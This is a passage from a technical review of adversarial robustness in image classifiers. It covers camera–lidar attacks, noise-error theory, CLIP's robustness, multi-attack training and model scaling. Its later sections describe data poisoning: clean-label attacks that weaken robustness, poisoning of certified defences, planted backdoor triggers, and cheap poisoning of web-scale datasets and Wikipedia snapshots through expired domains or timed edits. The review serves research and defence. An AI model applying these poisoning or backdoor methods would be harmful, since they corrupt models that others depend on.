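A second sensor adds features that no camera image contains. Lidar, for example, measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. In the weak-feature model, strong features with independent errors made a classifier more robust, and a camera and a lidar might provide such features because they measure different physical properties. Most self-driving systems in production combine several sensors, according to *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021). In principle, combining sensors makes an attack harder if the attacker can't fool all of them at once.

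Cao and colleagues tested that condition with physical objects designed to escape detection by both camera and lidar. An object's shape affects how it looks to a camera and where it reflects laser pulses, so a single change in shape can affect both sensors. The usual gradient search doesn't work directly because neither the sensing process nor the step that groups laser points into cells has a usable gradient. The researchers developed a method to get around both problems, then 3D-printed the objects and recorded them with a real camera and lidar. They report that the attack works from different vehicle positions and transfers between fusion algorithms.

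The protection a second sensor adds depends on whether attacks on the two sensors succeed independently. Suppose that a system reports an obstacle if either sensor detects it, and that separate attacks hide the obstacle from the camera 60% of the time and from the lidar 50% of the time. If the attacks succeed independently, they hide it from both sensors 30% of the time. An object designed to fool both sensors together could raise this to as much as 50%, even if it fools the lidar no more often than before. This reporting rule also makes false alarms easier to cause. If separate attacks make a non-existent obstacle appear to each sensor at the same rates, again independently, at least one sensor will report it 80% of the time.

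*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, treats multi-sensor fusion as an emerging threat. The added sensor provides new information but also gives an attacker another input to manipulate. Measuring its net effect would require training the same detector with and without lidar and exposing both versions to the same attack. A pixel budget has no direct equivalent for laser pulses, so the attack would have to be held constant in physical terms, such as the size and position of a printed object.

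## Experiments that widen the range of situations covered

Experiments can widen a training set's coverage by adding more natural variation, such as fog, drawings and camera noise, or more kinds of deliberate alteration. No training set can include everything, so the value of wider coverage depends largely on whether it also protects a classifier against changes that the training set leaves out.

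### Errors in random noise

Random noise is the natural variation with the clearest link to adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as one should expect, given how often classifiers fail on noisy images.

Their argument starts with a linear classifier, for which all the errors around an image lie beyond a flat boundary. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can push the image across it, and that part also has standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. If the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is therefore at an L2 distance of

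σ × z(μ)

where z(μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability μ. For μ = 1%, z is about 2.33, so at σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise itself is much longer. In a CIFAR-10 image its typical length is √3,072 × 0.1 ≈ 5.5, so a classifier that fails on only 1% of random changes of that size has an error about 24 times closer.

To test whether real networks behave this way, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most distances were close to the formula's prediction. Training on noisy images reduced errors on such images and also moved the nearest error further away. Adversarial training moved it somewhat further than the formula predicts.

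For a single image, though, the formula can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error. At σ = 0.08, one ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a poodle, and from that rate the formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246. PGD found a "poodle" error at 0.189, but an attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

An isoperimetric inequality like the one for spheres gives a bound for noisy images, rather than clean ones, that holds for every classifier. If a classifier mislabels a fraction μ of the copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, at least half of the copies lie within σ × z(μ) of an error, where z(μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. To keep the typical noisy copy safe from an L2 change of 0.5 at σ = 0.1, z has to be at least 5, which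 means an error rate below about 1 in 3.5 million. Training on noise leaves the error rate far higher than this. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images at σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

They also tested whether training with noise helps with other kinds of damage. The table gives the accuracy of an ImageNet network on several kinds, averaged over five levels of severity.

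| Change to the image | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Zoom blur | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |

The benefit carried over almost completely to another kind of noise, partly to pixelation and hardly at all to zoom blur. The classifiers became worse at handling fog and altered contrast. Adversarial training had the same weakness on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the most severe contrast change was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% after ordinary training.

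A change that people can barely see can undo the benefit of training on noise. The noise-trained ImageNet network correctly classified 57% of pictures with the strongest Gaussian noise, but only 10% when the same kind of noisy picture came from compressed JPEG files. The compression left faint traces that the training images did not have.

### CLIP and natural variation

OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million web images with captions, which cover a far wider range of natural variation than noise alone. It has one network for images and one for text, trained to give similar outputs for a picture and its caption. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest match.

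CLIP models cope unusually well with natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original ImageNet test set with new photographs, most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP models lose about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. They measured effective robustness:

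effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test set − accuracy expected from the ImageNet score

The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. Subtracting it removes the part of the gain that any model with higher accuracy would show.

To test whether captions were responsible, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained the same image network once on the captions and once on the class labels. The two versions had about the same effective robustness, which was much lower than that of OpenAI's models.

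They then removed nearly all the language from a training set known to help, a collection of 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Changing the phrases used for classification didn't explain CLIP's advantage either, nor did contrastive training on ImageNet.

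The number of training images also did not explain CLIP's robustness. Earlier studies found that randomly discarding training images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training distribution. Their experiments strongly support the distribution as the cause, but they compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity alone.

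*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that a CLIP model trained only on natural photographs lost much of its advantage on drawings and other renditions, where its effective robustness was much closer to that of ImageNet models. Its results on natural shifts barely changed. CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to sketches thus depended heavily on having seen sketches and similar pictures in training. On photographs, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) found CLIP generally more robust than other groups of models on six of ten visual factors, but less robust to changes in pose.

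Fang and colleagues did not test adversarial changes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) included them and found that CLIP did better than standard models under natural shifts but generally not on the rest of the benchmark. *Robust CLIP* (2024) likewise treats CLIP as vulnerable to adversarial attacks and uses adversarial fine-tuning to protect its image network.

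Training on hundreds of millions of varied pictures alone therefore does not make a classifier resist small worst-case changes. The AdvXL networks, which did become robust, also learned from web pictures and captions, but they trained on attacked versions of the pictures. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) finds that adversarial fine-tuning, which also uses attacked pictures, makes the image network less sensitive to pixel changes, but argues that it also makes the network less expressive, which is a drawback in a general-purpose model.

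*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) found that adversarially fine-tuning CLIP's image network does not protect its text network. With only the image network fine-tuned this way, accuracy on news articles was almost zero when an attacker could make four character edits. Only models with both networks adversarially fine-tuned resisted attacks on both images and text.

### Training against several kinds of attack

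Adversarial training can cover several kinds of alteration to the same image, but robustness to one can conflict with robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that this conflict occurs in the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. They compare L-infinity attacks with attacks limited in the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, which allows a few large changes or many tiny ones.

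In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, an L-infinity budget of 0.04 reverses the weak features but not the strong one. An L1 budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it shifts each weak feature by only 0.0002 when spread evenly over them.

An input whose strong feature points to class +1 and whose weak features point to class −1 could be a +1 input after an L-infinity attack or a −1 input after an L1 attack. The attackers can make these cases look exactly alike, so a classifier gains accuracy on one only by losing it on the other. Averaged over both attacks, no classifier for this data can be right more than half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh prove an almost equally strong conflict between resisting L-infinity changes and resisting small rotations and shifts of the image.

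The results for photographs are less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh attacked each training image in two ways and trained on whichever version gave the higher loss. They used L-infinity budgets of 4/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, an L1 budget of about 7.8 for CIFAR-10, and rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. The first two accuracy columns below show accuracy when the attacker picks the more damaging attack for each image.

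| Dataset and attacks | Trained on L-infinity only | Trained on both | Best possible without a conflict | Trained on both, mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 16.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotation | 8.7% | 65.7% | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity and rotation | 0.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% | 62.6% |

The "best possible" figure comes from two separate networks, each trained and tested on a different attack, and is the lower of their two accuracies. Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against the other, and training against both scored 5 to 8 points below the "best possible" figure. The CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so having too few images may explain part of the gap.

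In the last column, the attacker splits the budget between the two kinds of change, for example using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed pixel change. Training had covered each kind separately but not the combinations. On MNIST, combining them lowered accuracy by another 21 points. Combining L1 and L-infinity changes on CIFAR-10 lowered it by only 3 points, which fits a proof by Tramèr and Boneh that such mixtures give an attacker no advantage against a linear classifier.

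Training a network against an attack doesn't guarantee that it resists that attack. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together. It seemed to resist gradient-based attacks, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%. The trained network's first layer filtered out pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and L-infinity changes could not lift them past this threshold. L1 and L2 changes can raise a few pixels well above it, but the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so the attacks used in training missed these changes.

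The same thresholding explains an exception to the link between noise errors and adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues found that the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but did no better in random noise.

Random sampling can also miss the worst cases of an alteration. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) reports that training on randomly rotated and shifted images made networks more robust to random rotations and shifts, but not significantly more robust to the worst ones. This training also sometimes lowered standard accuracy. Training on the most damaging of ten random versions of each image covers the worst cases better.

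### New shapes, colours and budgets

Protection sometimes extends to alterations that were not in the training set. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* by laying semi-transparent patterns of coloured polygons over ImageNet pictures. They fine-tuned three copies of ResNet50, a standard image network, for three epochs, with patterns on half of the images. The first copy was trained on one triangular pattern in one colour scheme, the second on that pattern in two colour schemes, and the third on random patterns in the same two schemes.

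All three fine-tuned copies resisted shapes they were not trained on. Masks made of 5-sided and 20-sided polygons had attack success rates of 38.7% and 46.8% on the original network, but under 16% on every copy. Changing the number of polygons or rotating the pattern also made little difference.

The first copy correctly classified 87.2% of pictures from a ten-class subset of ImageNet when they were overlaid with a hexagonal pattern at twice the opacity used in training, compared with 26.2% for the original network and 93.3% for six human participants. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the copies scored between 75% and 77%, below the 80.0% that Zimmerli and colleagues list for the original.

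The protection did not carry over well to new colours. The copy trained on one colour scheme was more vulnerable to the other two, and all three copies did worse on a scheme that none of them had been trained on. The two copies trained on two schemes lost less. The copy trained on random patterns did best when both the shape and the colour scheme were new, so varied training helped somewhat outside the range it covered.

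These masks were fixed in advance, with no search for the most damaging one. The 16% attack success rate therefore applies only to these few patterns, and an attacker who adjusted the shape and colours to the network might achieve a higher rate.

A change in budget may be easier to handle than a change in colour, because budgets form a single scale. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) reports that robust models often overfit to the budget used in training. Hou and Liu trained one network over a range of budgets and gave it the assumed budget as an extra input. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, it matched or beat networks that each specialised in one budget, and it also worked at budgets not used in training. This is evidence of generalisation across amounts of change, which is much narrower than robustness to new kinds of change.

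### Why a list of scenarios cannot bound the worst case

Accuracy on a list of tests, like accuracy under any single attack, is only an upper bound on a classifier's worst-case accuracy, because an attacker may also make changes outside the list. Adding another scenario can lower the bound but can't guarantee a minimum accuracy.

Listing every combination of damage is impractical. The benchmark that Ford and colleagues used has 15 kinds of damage at five levels each, or 75 tests in total. If each kind can be absent or present at any of its five levels, there are 6¹⁵, or about 470 billion, combinations, ignoring the order in which they are applied. Covering the input space itself is even harder because the nearest-neighbour guarantee requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input values.

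A robustness certificate also covers only a stated range. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test of whether a network's classification stays the same when an image is sheared (slanted sideways). The method certified 76 of 100 correctly classified images for shears of up to 0.1, but only 4 for shears of up to 0.2. Some of the other 96 may also be robust, because the method had a limit of 20 minutes per image.

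Wider coverage is still useful for conditions that occur without an attacker. Testing at several levels of severity helps to find the gaps, because one classifier may fail in any snow and another only when an object is heavily obscured. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests more than 40 ImageNet classifiers on natural changes that gradually increase in severity.

Poor coverage also limits robust accuracy in those conditions. If a network misclassifies many low-contrast images without an attack, it will misclassify at least as many under attack. Adding such images to adversarial training could raise that limit.

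Training on a wider range of deliberate alterations helps most when it includes the worst version of each known attack, not just random examples. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies how a defender can keep training an existing model on new types of attack as they appear. This approach leaves the classifier exposed to a new attack until the defender learns of it, but nobody has to predict every attack in advance.

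## Studies of tampered training data

Widening a training set's coverage usually means collecting data from more sources, which gives more people a chance to tamper with it. Correctly labeled data can still have been tampered with, so deciding whether to trust the data also requires asking who could have changed it and what they wanted.

Some attackers tamper with training data to lower a classifier's standard accuracy. Others plant a hidden trigger, a mark that makes the classifier give a chosen answer whenever it appears in an input. An attacker can also make the classifier easier to fool with adversarial examples without lowering its standard accuracy. This last kind of attack is the most relevant to whether robustness depends on the data, and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal it.

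### Lowering standard accuracy

The simplest way to damage a classifier is to train it on wrong labels. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses label flipping to study general loss of accuracy in older kinds of classifier. Neural networks are harder to damage this way. Paleka and Sanyal cite work by Lu and colleagues in which, on some datasets, deliberately chosen poison lowered test accuracy about as much as random wrong labels did.

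Small changes to the training images can do far more damage. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) compared several such attacks on CIFAR-10. Each altered every training image by at most 8/255 and kept the correct labels. The most damaging one lowered an ordinarily trained network's standard accuracy from 94.2% to 8.6%. Adversarial training on the same altered images gave 77.4% standard accuracy and 46.1% under AutoAttack, close to the 82.2% and 47.0% from adversarial training on clean images. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes of this size, so it largely prevents the damage.

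### Weakening robustness while accuracy looks normal

Tao and colleagues then looked for poison that would survive adversarial training. They explain the effect with a version of the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose that the weak features have a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the correct class, and that the attacker can change any value by 0.04. If the attacker strengthens the weak features in the training set, their mean there becomes 0.06. Adversarial training at a budget of 0.04 can only reduce it to

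0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02

which still points to the correct class, so the classifier learns to rely on these features. Inputs in use have the true mean of 0.02, and an attack of 0.04 turns it into −0.02. With 10,000 weak features and a noise level of 1/3 in every feature, the best linear classifier under this training has less than 1% robust accuracy. A classifier that used only the strong feature would have 99.8%.

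In this model, the harmful change makes the training data look easier to classify. Shifting the features against the correct label does no harm, because adversarial training then gives the weak features no weight.

The results on photographs follow the same pattern. Tao and colleagues altered every training image by up to 8/255, kept the labels, and trained the same network adversarially at 8/255 on the clean and the altered images.

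| Dataset | Standard accuracy, clean data | Standard accuracy, altered data | Accuracy under AutoAttack, clean data | Accuracy under AutoAttack, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 88.1% | 47.0% | 35.4% |
| House numbers | 94.0% | 96.1% | 50.5% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 24.3% | 18.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.3% | 55.9% | 18.5% | 12.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 43% to 60% with the poisoned dataset. Only the training images differed, so this is direct evidence that data affect robustness. The poisoned dataset also gave higher standard accuracy, so an engineer who compared only that measure would choose it.

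However, the attack needs control over most of the data. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 images altered, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 50.6%, the same as with no images altered. It fell to 47.0% with 60% altered and to 37.6% with all of them altered. With 60% altered, discarding the altered images and training on the clean 40% lowered accuracy further, to 45.0%, presumably because the altered images still show real objects such as cats and trucks.

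Adversarial training works better with a larger perturbation budget. If the attacker moved each training image by at most ε, everything within ε of the original image lies within 2ε of the altered one. Tao and colleagues prove that a low adversarial training loss at 2ε is therefore enough for robustness at ε. Training on the poisoned CIFAR-10 with a budget of 14/255 raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.6%, with 80.0% standard accuracy.

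*Deferred Poisoning* (2024) describes a poisoned network that had the same validation accuracy as the clean one, 0.72, but was significantly more vulnerable to both adversarial examples and natural noise.

### Poisoning a certified defence

Proofs of robustness also depend on the training data. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, attacked a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the most common answer has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, no L2 change smaller than

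σ/2 × (z(q) − z(p))

can alter the result. Here σ is the noise level, and z is again the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds with the given probability. At σ = 0.25, a vote of 90% to 10% guarantees the answer up to a distance of 0.32, while a vote of 60% to 40% guarantees it only up to 0.06.

Mehra and colleagues altered only images of ships, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, and changed each colour value by at most 0.03. They kept the labels and retrained the networks from scratch. The table gives the results on unaltered test images of ships at σ = 0.25. The certified radius is the distance up to which the proof holds, and counts as zero for misclassified images.

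| Training method | Certified accuracy, clean data | Certified accuracy, poisoned data | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 85.8% | 26.8% | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| MACER (maximises the radius) | 83.8% | 72.4% | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| SmoothAdv (adversarial training with noise) | 78.8% | 55.8% | 0.50 | 0.27 |

"Certified accuracy" here counts every correctly classified image with a radius above zero, so it nearly equals the defended classifier's standard accuracy on ships. The poison therefore lowered standard accuracy as well as robustness, and a test on trusted pictures of ships would reveal it. But robustness also fell among the ships still classified correctly. For MACER, their average radius dropped from about 0.71 to 0.52.

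The proofs remain valid for the poisoned networks, but the guarantees are smaller. The networks trained on random noise also became easier to attack in practice. The average L2 change PGD needed to fool them fell from 1.75 to 0.13.

The effect of tampering depends on the size of the change as well as the share of images altered. Mehra and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear classifier, altering a tenth of a class has the same effect as altering all of it by a tenth as much.

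### Planted triggers

Adversarial training can make planted triggers more effective. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) added a trigger, a small visible mark, to some training images of one class and left the labels correct. They then measured how often the mark made a network assign test images to that class.

| Dataset | Accuracy under PGD, ordinary training | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training | Trigger success, ordinary training | Trigger success, adversarial training |
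|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 93.4% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues say they marked 5% of the training examples. On ImageNet this can't mean 5% of the whole dataset, because one class holds only about 0.1% of it. When they reduced the stated share to 1%, the trigger still worked 88.9% of the time on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with 15.2% on the ordinary one.

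Their explanation is that adversarial training steers a network from non-robust features towards robust ones. A visible mark that appears only in one class is a strong clue to the label, and small pixel changes can't erase it. The mark changes a few pixels by far more than the usual perturbation budget allows, so high robust accuracy doesn't show whether a network contains a trigger.

The size of this conflict depends on the kind of adversarial training. The meta-review that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper makes a narrower claim, that robust models rely on different features and so more readily pick up triggers that match the class label. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that training on spatially altered images gives notable protection against common patch triggers, but *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several studies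 which generally find that some kinds of adversarial robustness may increase vulnerability to triggers. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested a trigger that was a type of adversarial perturbation, which adversarial training might be expected to neutralise. On three CIFAR-10 architectures, adversarial training raised robust accuracy significantly but did not reduce the trigger's success rate.

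Robust networks may at least be easier to repair. Weng and colleagues applied a method that reconstructs likely triggers after training and teaches the network to ignore them. The method reduced the success rate of a complex trigger on CIFAR-10 to 1.2% in an adversarially trained network and to 39.3% in an ordinary one. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the ordinary network had learned the trigger from mislabelled images.

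### Malicious labels and random ones

One might expect wrong labels chosen by an attacker to do much more damage than the same number scattered at random. For classifiers that interpolate their training data, Paleka and Sanyal prove that the difference is limited. They compare a poisoner, who places mislabelled examples wherever they do the most harm, with uniform noise, which flips each label with the same probability. The measure is the adversarial risk that even the most robust interpolating classifier must have. If the poisoner can force a substantial risk at a budget of ε, then

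risk from uniform noise at 2ε ≥ 1/2 × risk from the poisoner at ε

provided that the randomly mislabelled training set is larger by roughly a logarithmic factor.

Each of the poisoner's examples endangers the inputs in a ball of radius ε around it. Some of these balls contain very few inputs, but the others together hold at least half of the endangered inputs. A randomly mislabeled example that falls anywhere in a ball is at most 2ε from every other point in it, so with a perturbation budget of 2ε it endangers the whole ball.

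With random noise, many wrong labels land in balls that already have one, which produces the logarithm. If each wrong label is equally likely to land in any of 1,000 balls, hitting them all takes about 7,500 wrong labels on average. "Slightly more data" can therefore mean several times as much. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 is also a large change.

The theorem suggests that for overall robustness, the number of evenly spread wrong labels matters more than whether someone added them on purpose. It doesn't cover planted triggers or attacks on a single prediction. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the data so that the model approves a particular loan. Even for a linear classifier, computing exactly how well a prediction withstands such label changes is NP-complete.

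### How exposed real datasets are

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can alter the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could. The largest image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. After the list is published, both the picture at an address and the owner of the address can change.

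At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, one of the datasets used to train the AdvXL networks, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% to 0.6% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their web addresses had expired.

Tampering with a very small share of the training data can be enough to cause a targeted error. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, without changing any captions. A CLIP-type model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label 60% of the time. In a similar test, an image safety filter wrongly flagged a chosen picture more than 90% of the time.

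Earlier attacks had succeeded on models trained with 3 million images, often by altering about 0.01% of the data, or 300 images. The new test used a dataset more than a hundred times larger but altered only about three times as many images, or 1,000. The number of altered images may therefore matter more than their share of the data, although the earlier attackers could also change captions, and fewer than 1,000 images might have been enough in the new test.

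The attack of Tao and colleagues did almost no damage with 20% of the images altered, so an outsider with a few hundred dollars could not carry it out. A more plausible attacker would control the whole dataset. Tao and colleagues imagine an organisation that releases data for outside review but wants to stop competitors from using the data to build a robust model.

Text datasets, which are mainly used to train language models, have a similar weakness. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but the periodic copies that developers download can preserve it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in a copy of English Wikipedia. The estimate ignores editing limits and bans, and it does not cover how much the edits would harm a language model.

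The researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness in image datasets. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, only one domain matched the pattern expected of an attack, and it was serving advertisements. They found no match in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a sample of its domains, and about 175 million of its images had changed since its release.

### What provenance checks can secure

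Provenance checks establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed them since. The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image, and the downloader discards any file that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six image datasets, including LAION-400M, added such hashes, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. Three large datasets published later did not include hashes.

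A hash fully protects against a swap made after the maintainer computed it, as long as the maintainer is honest and the user runs the check. But the check also rejects harmless changes, and websites often resize and recompress images. Of the 3.3 million images in the dataset mentioned above, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original files. A strict check would discard more than 60% of the available images, which could reduce coverage. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass them.

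Hashes don't protect against tampering that happened before they were computed. When the COYO-700M dataset was released in August 2022, after nearly a year of collection, at least 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for a total of under $1,000. To cover the period between collection and release, a maintainer has to compute the hashes when collecting the images. A copy of Wikipedia can include a bad edit that was live when the copy was made, so Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each copy back while trusted editors correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism removed from about 50% to 90%.

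A hash cannot show whether an image was sound or its label correct when the maintainer recorded the hash. If an organisation weakened its own dataset before release, every file would still match its published hash. A recipient could find the weakness by training one network on the dataset and an identical one on similar data from an independent source, then comparing their robust accuracy.

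## Comparisons of many models and many studies

Retraining a network on a second dataset is rarely practical when the first held billions of images. Researchers can instead run the same tests on models that other teams have already trained and look for what the robust ones have in common. This covers a much wider range of datasets than an experiment can, but the models differ in many ways at once, so any pattern may have several causes.

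### Thirty-six models under the same alterations

Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to about 22 billion images. All of them had ordinary training, not adversarial training. The researchers altered ImageNet pictures in six ways:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles at four strengths
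- semi-transparent polygons in seven versions, like the masks in their fine-tuning experiment
- objects cut out and pasted onto a black or noisy background
- 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five levels of severity
- paintings, embroidery, sketches and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes

Many of these changes are plainly visible. Their size was not limited, and all the attacks were black-box. Zimmerli and colleagues averaged the attack success rate within each of the six families and then across the families. The table shows some of the results, along with a few averages calculated from the published figures.

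| Model | Training images | Parameters | Average attack success rate | Artistic renditions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 1.14 billion | 10.3% | 17.9% |
| SigLIP2-SO400 | 22 billion | 1.14 billion | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| SwinV2-L | 14 million | 198 million | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (MetaCLIP) | 2.5 billion | 428 million | 24.3% | 8.3% |
| DINOv2-S | 142 million | 23 million | 32.6% | 40.7% |
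| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION-2B) | 2 billion | 151 million | 40.2% | 19.5% |
| ResNet50 | 1.2 million | 26 million | 47.5% | 56.5% |

DINOv2 is a family of networks trained without labels on a curated set of images. SigLIP2, like CLIP, was trained on web images and their captions. The training method made little difference overall. The average rate was 27.9% for models trained to match images with text, 28.4% for those trained without labels and 34.3% for those trained with labels, and the groups overlapped a lot.

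### Separating data from model size

Zimmerli and colleagues first fitted one line for the number of training images and another for the number of parameters:

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(images)

attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

Having ten times as many images was therefore associated with a rate about 3.2 points lower, and having ten times as many parameters with a rate about 13.4 points lower. Neither line predicts individual models well. Based on calculations from the published results, the number of images accounts for about 14% of the variation between models, and the number of parameters for about 29%.

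Larger models usually have larger training sets, and the correlation between the two sizes was 0.59 in this sample. To separate their effects, the researchers fitted both together:

attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

For models of equal size, ten times as many images now lowers the expected rate by only half a point. The rest of the original 3.2 points comes from model size. In this sample, ten times as many images went with about 1.6 times as many parameters, which by itself lowers the expected rate by

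12.53 × log₁₀(1.6) ≈ 2.6 points

The half-point estimate is very uncertain, and Zimmerli and colleagues give no error bars. An ordinary regression on their published results reproduces the formula almost exactly. Its 95% confidence interval for the effect of ten times as many images runs from a fall of about 3.7 points to a rise of about 2.8. Even this interval is too narrow, because the regression treats the 36 models as independent when many belong to the same family.

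Pairs of models with the same or nearly the same network are better evidence about the effect of the training data. The last column of this table scales each difference to a tenfold increase in images.

| Network | Images | Attack success rate | Fall per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION) | 413 million → 2 billion | 41.9% → 40.2% | 2.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (MetaCLIP) | 400 million → 2.5 billion | 27.1% → 24.3% | 3.5 points |
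| BEiTv2-B | 1.2 million → 14 million | 25.4% → 20.1% | 5.0 points |

These pairs suggest that data volume matters more than the two-variable formula implies, although the larger datasets may also have differed in content. BEiTv2's gain was very uneven. Its rate on objects pasted onto one noisy background fell from 61.1% to 23.9%, while its average rate under random colour changes stayed almost the same.

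Model size still had a larger effect. The four DINOv2 networks were all trained on the same 142 million images, and the rate fell from 32.6% for the smallest to 10.3% for the largest, which has fifty times as many parameters. That is a drop of about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, close to what the formula gives.

### Curation and coverage

Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality can matter more than volume, mainly because DINOv2-G did better than SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images. But they did not train the same network on curated and on uncurated images, and the pattern looks different among smaller models. DINOv2-B, with 87 million parameters, had a rate of 22.1%, while the better BEiTv2 network, which is the same size, had a rate of 20.1% with a tenth as many training images. Much of DINOv2-G's advantage may therefore come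 from its size.

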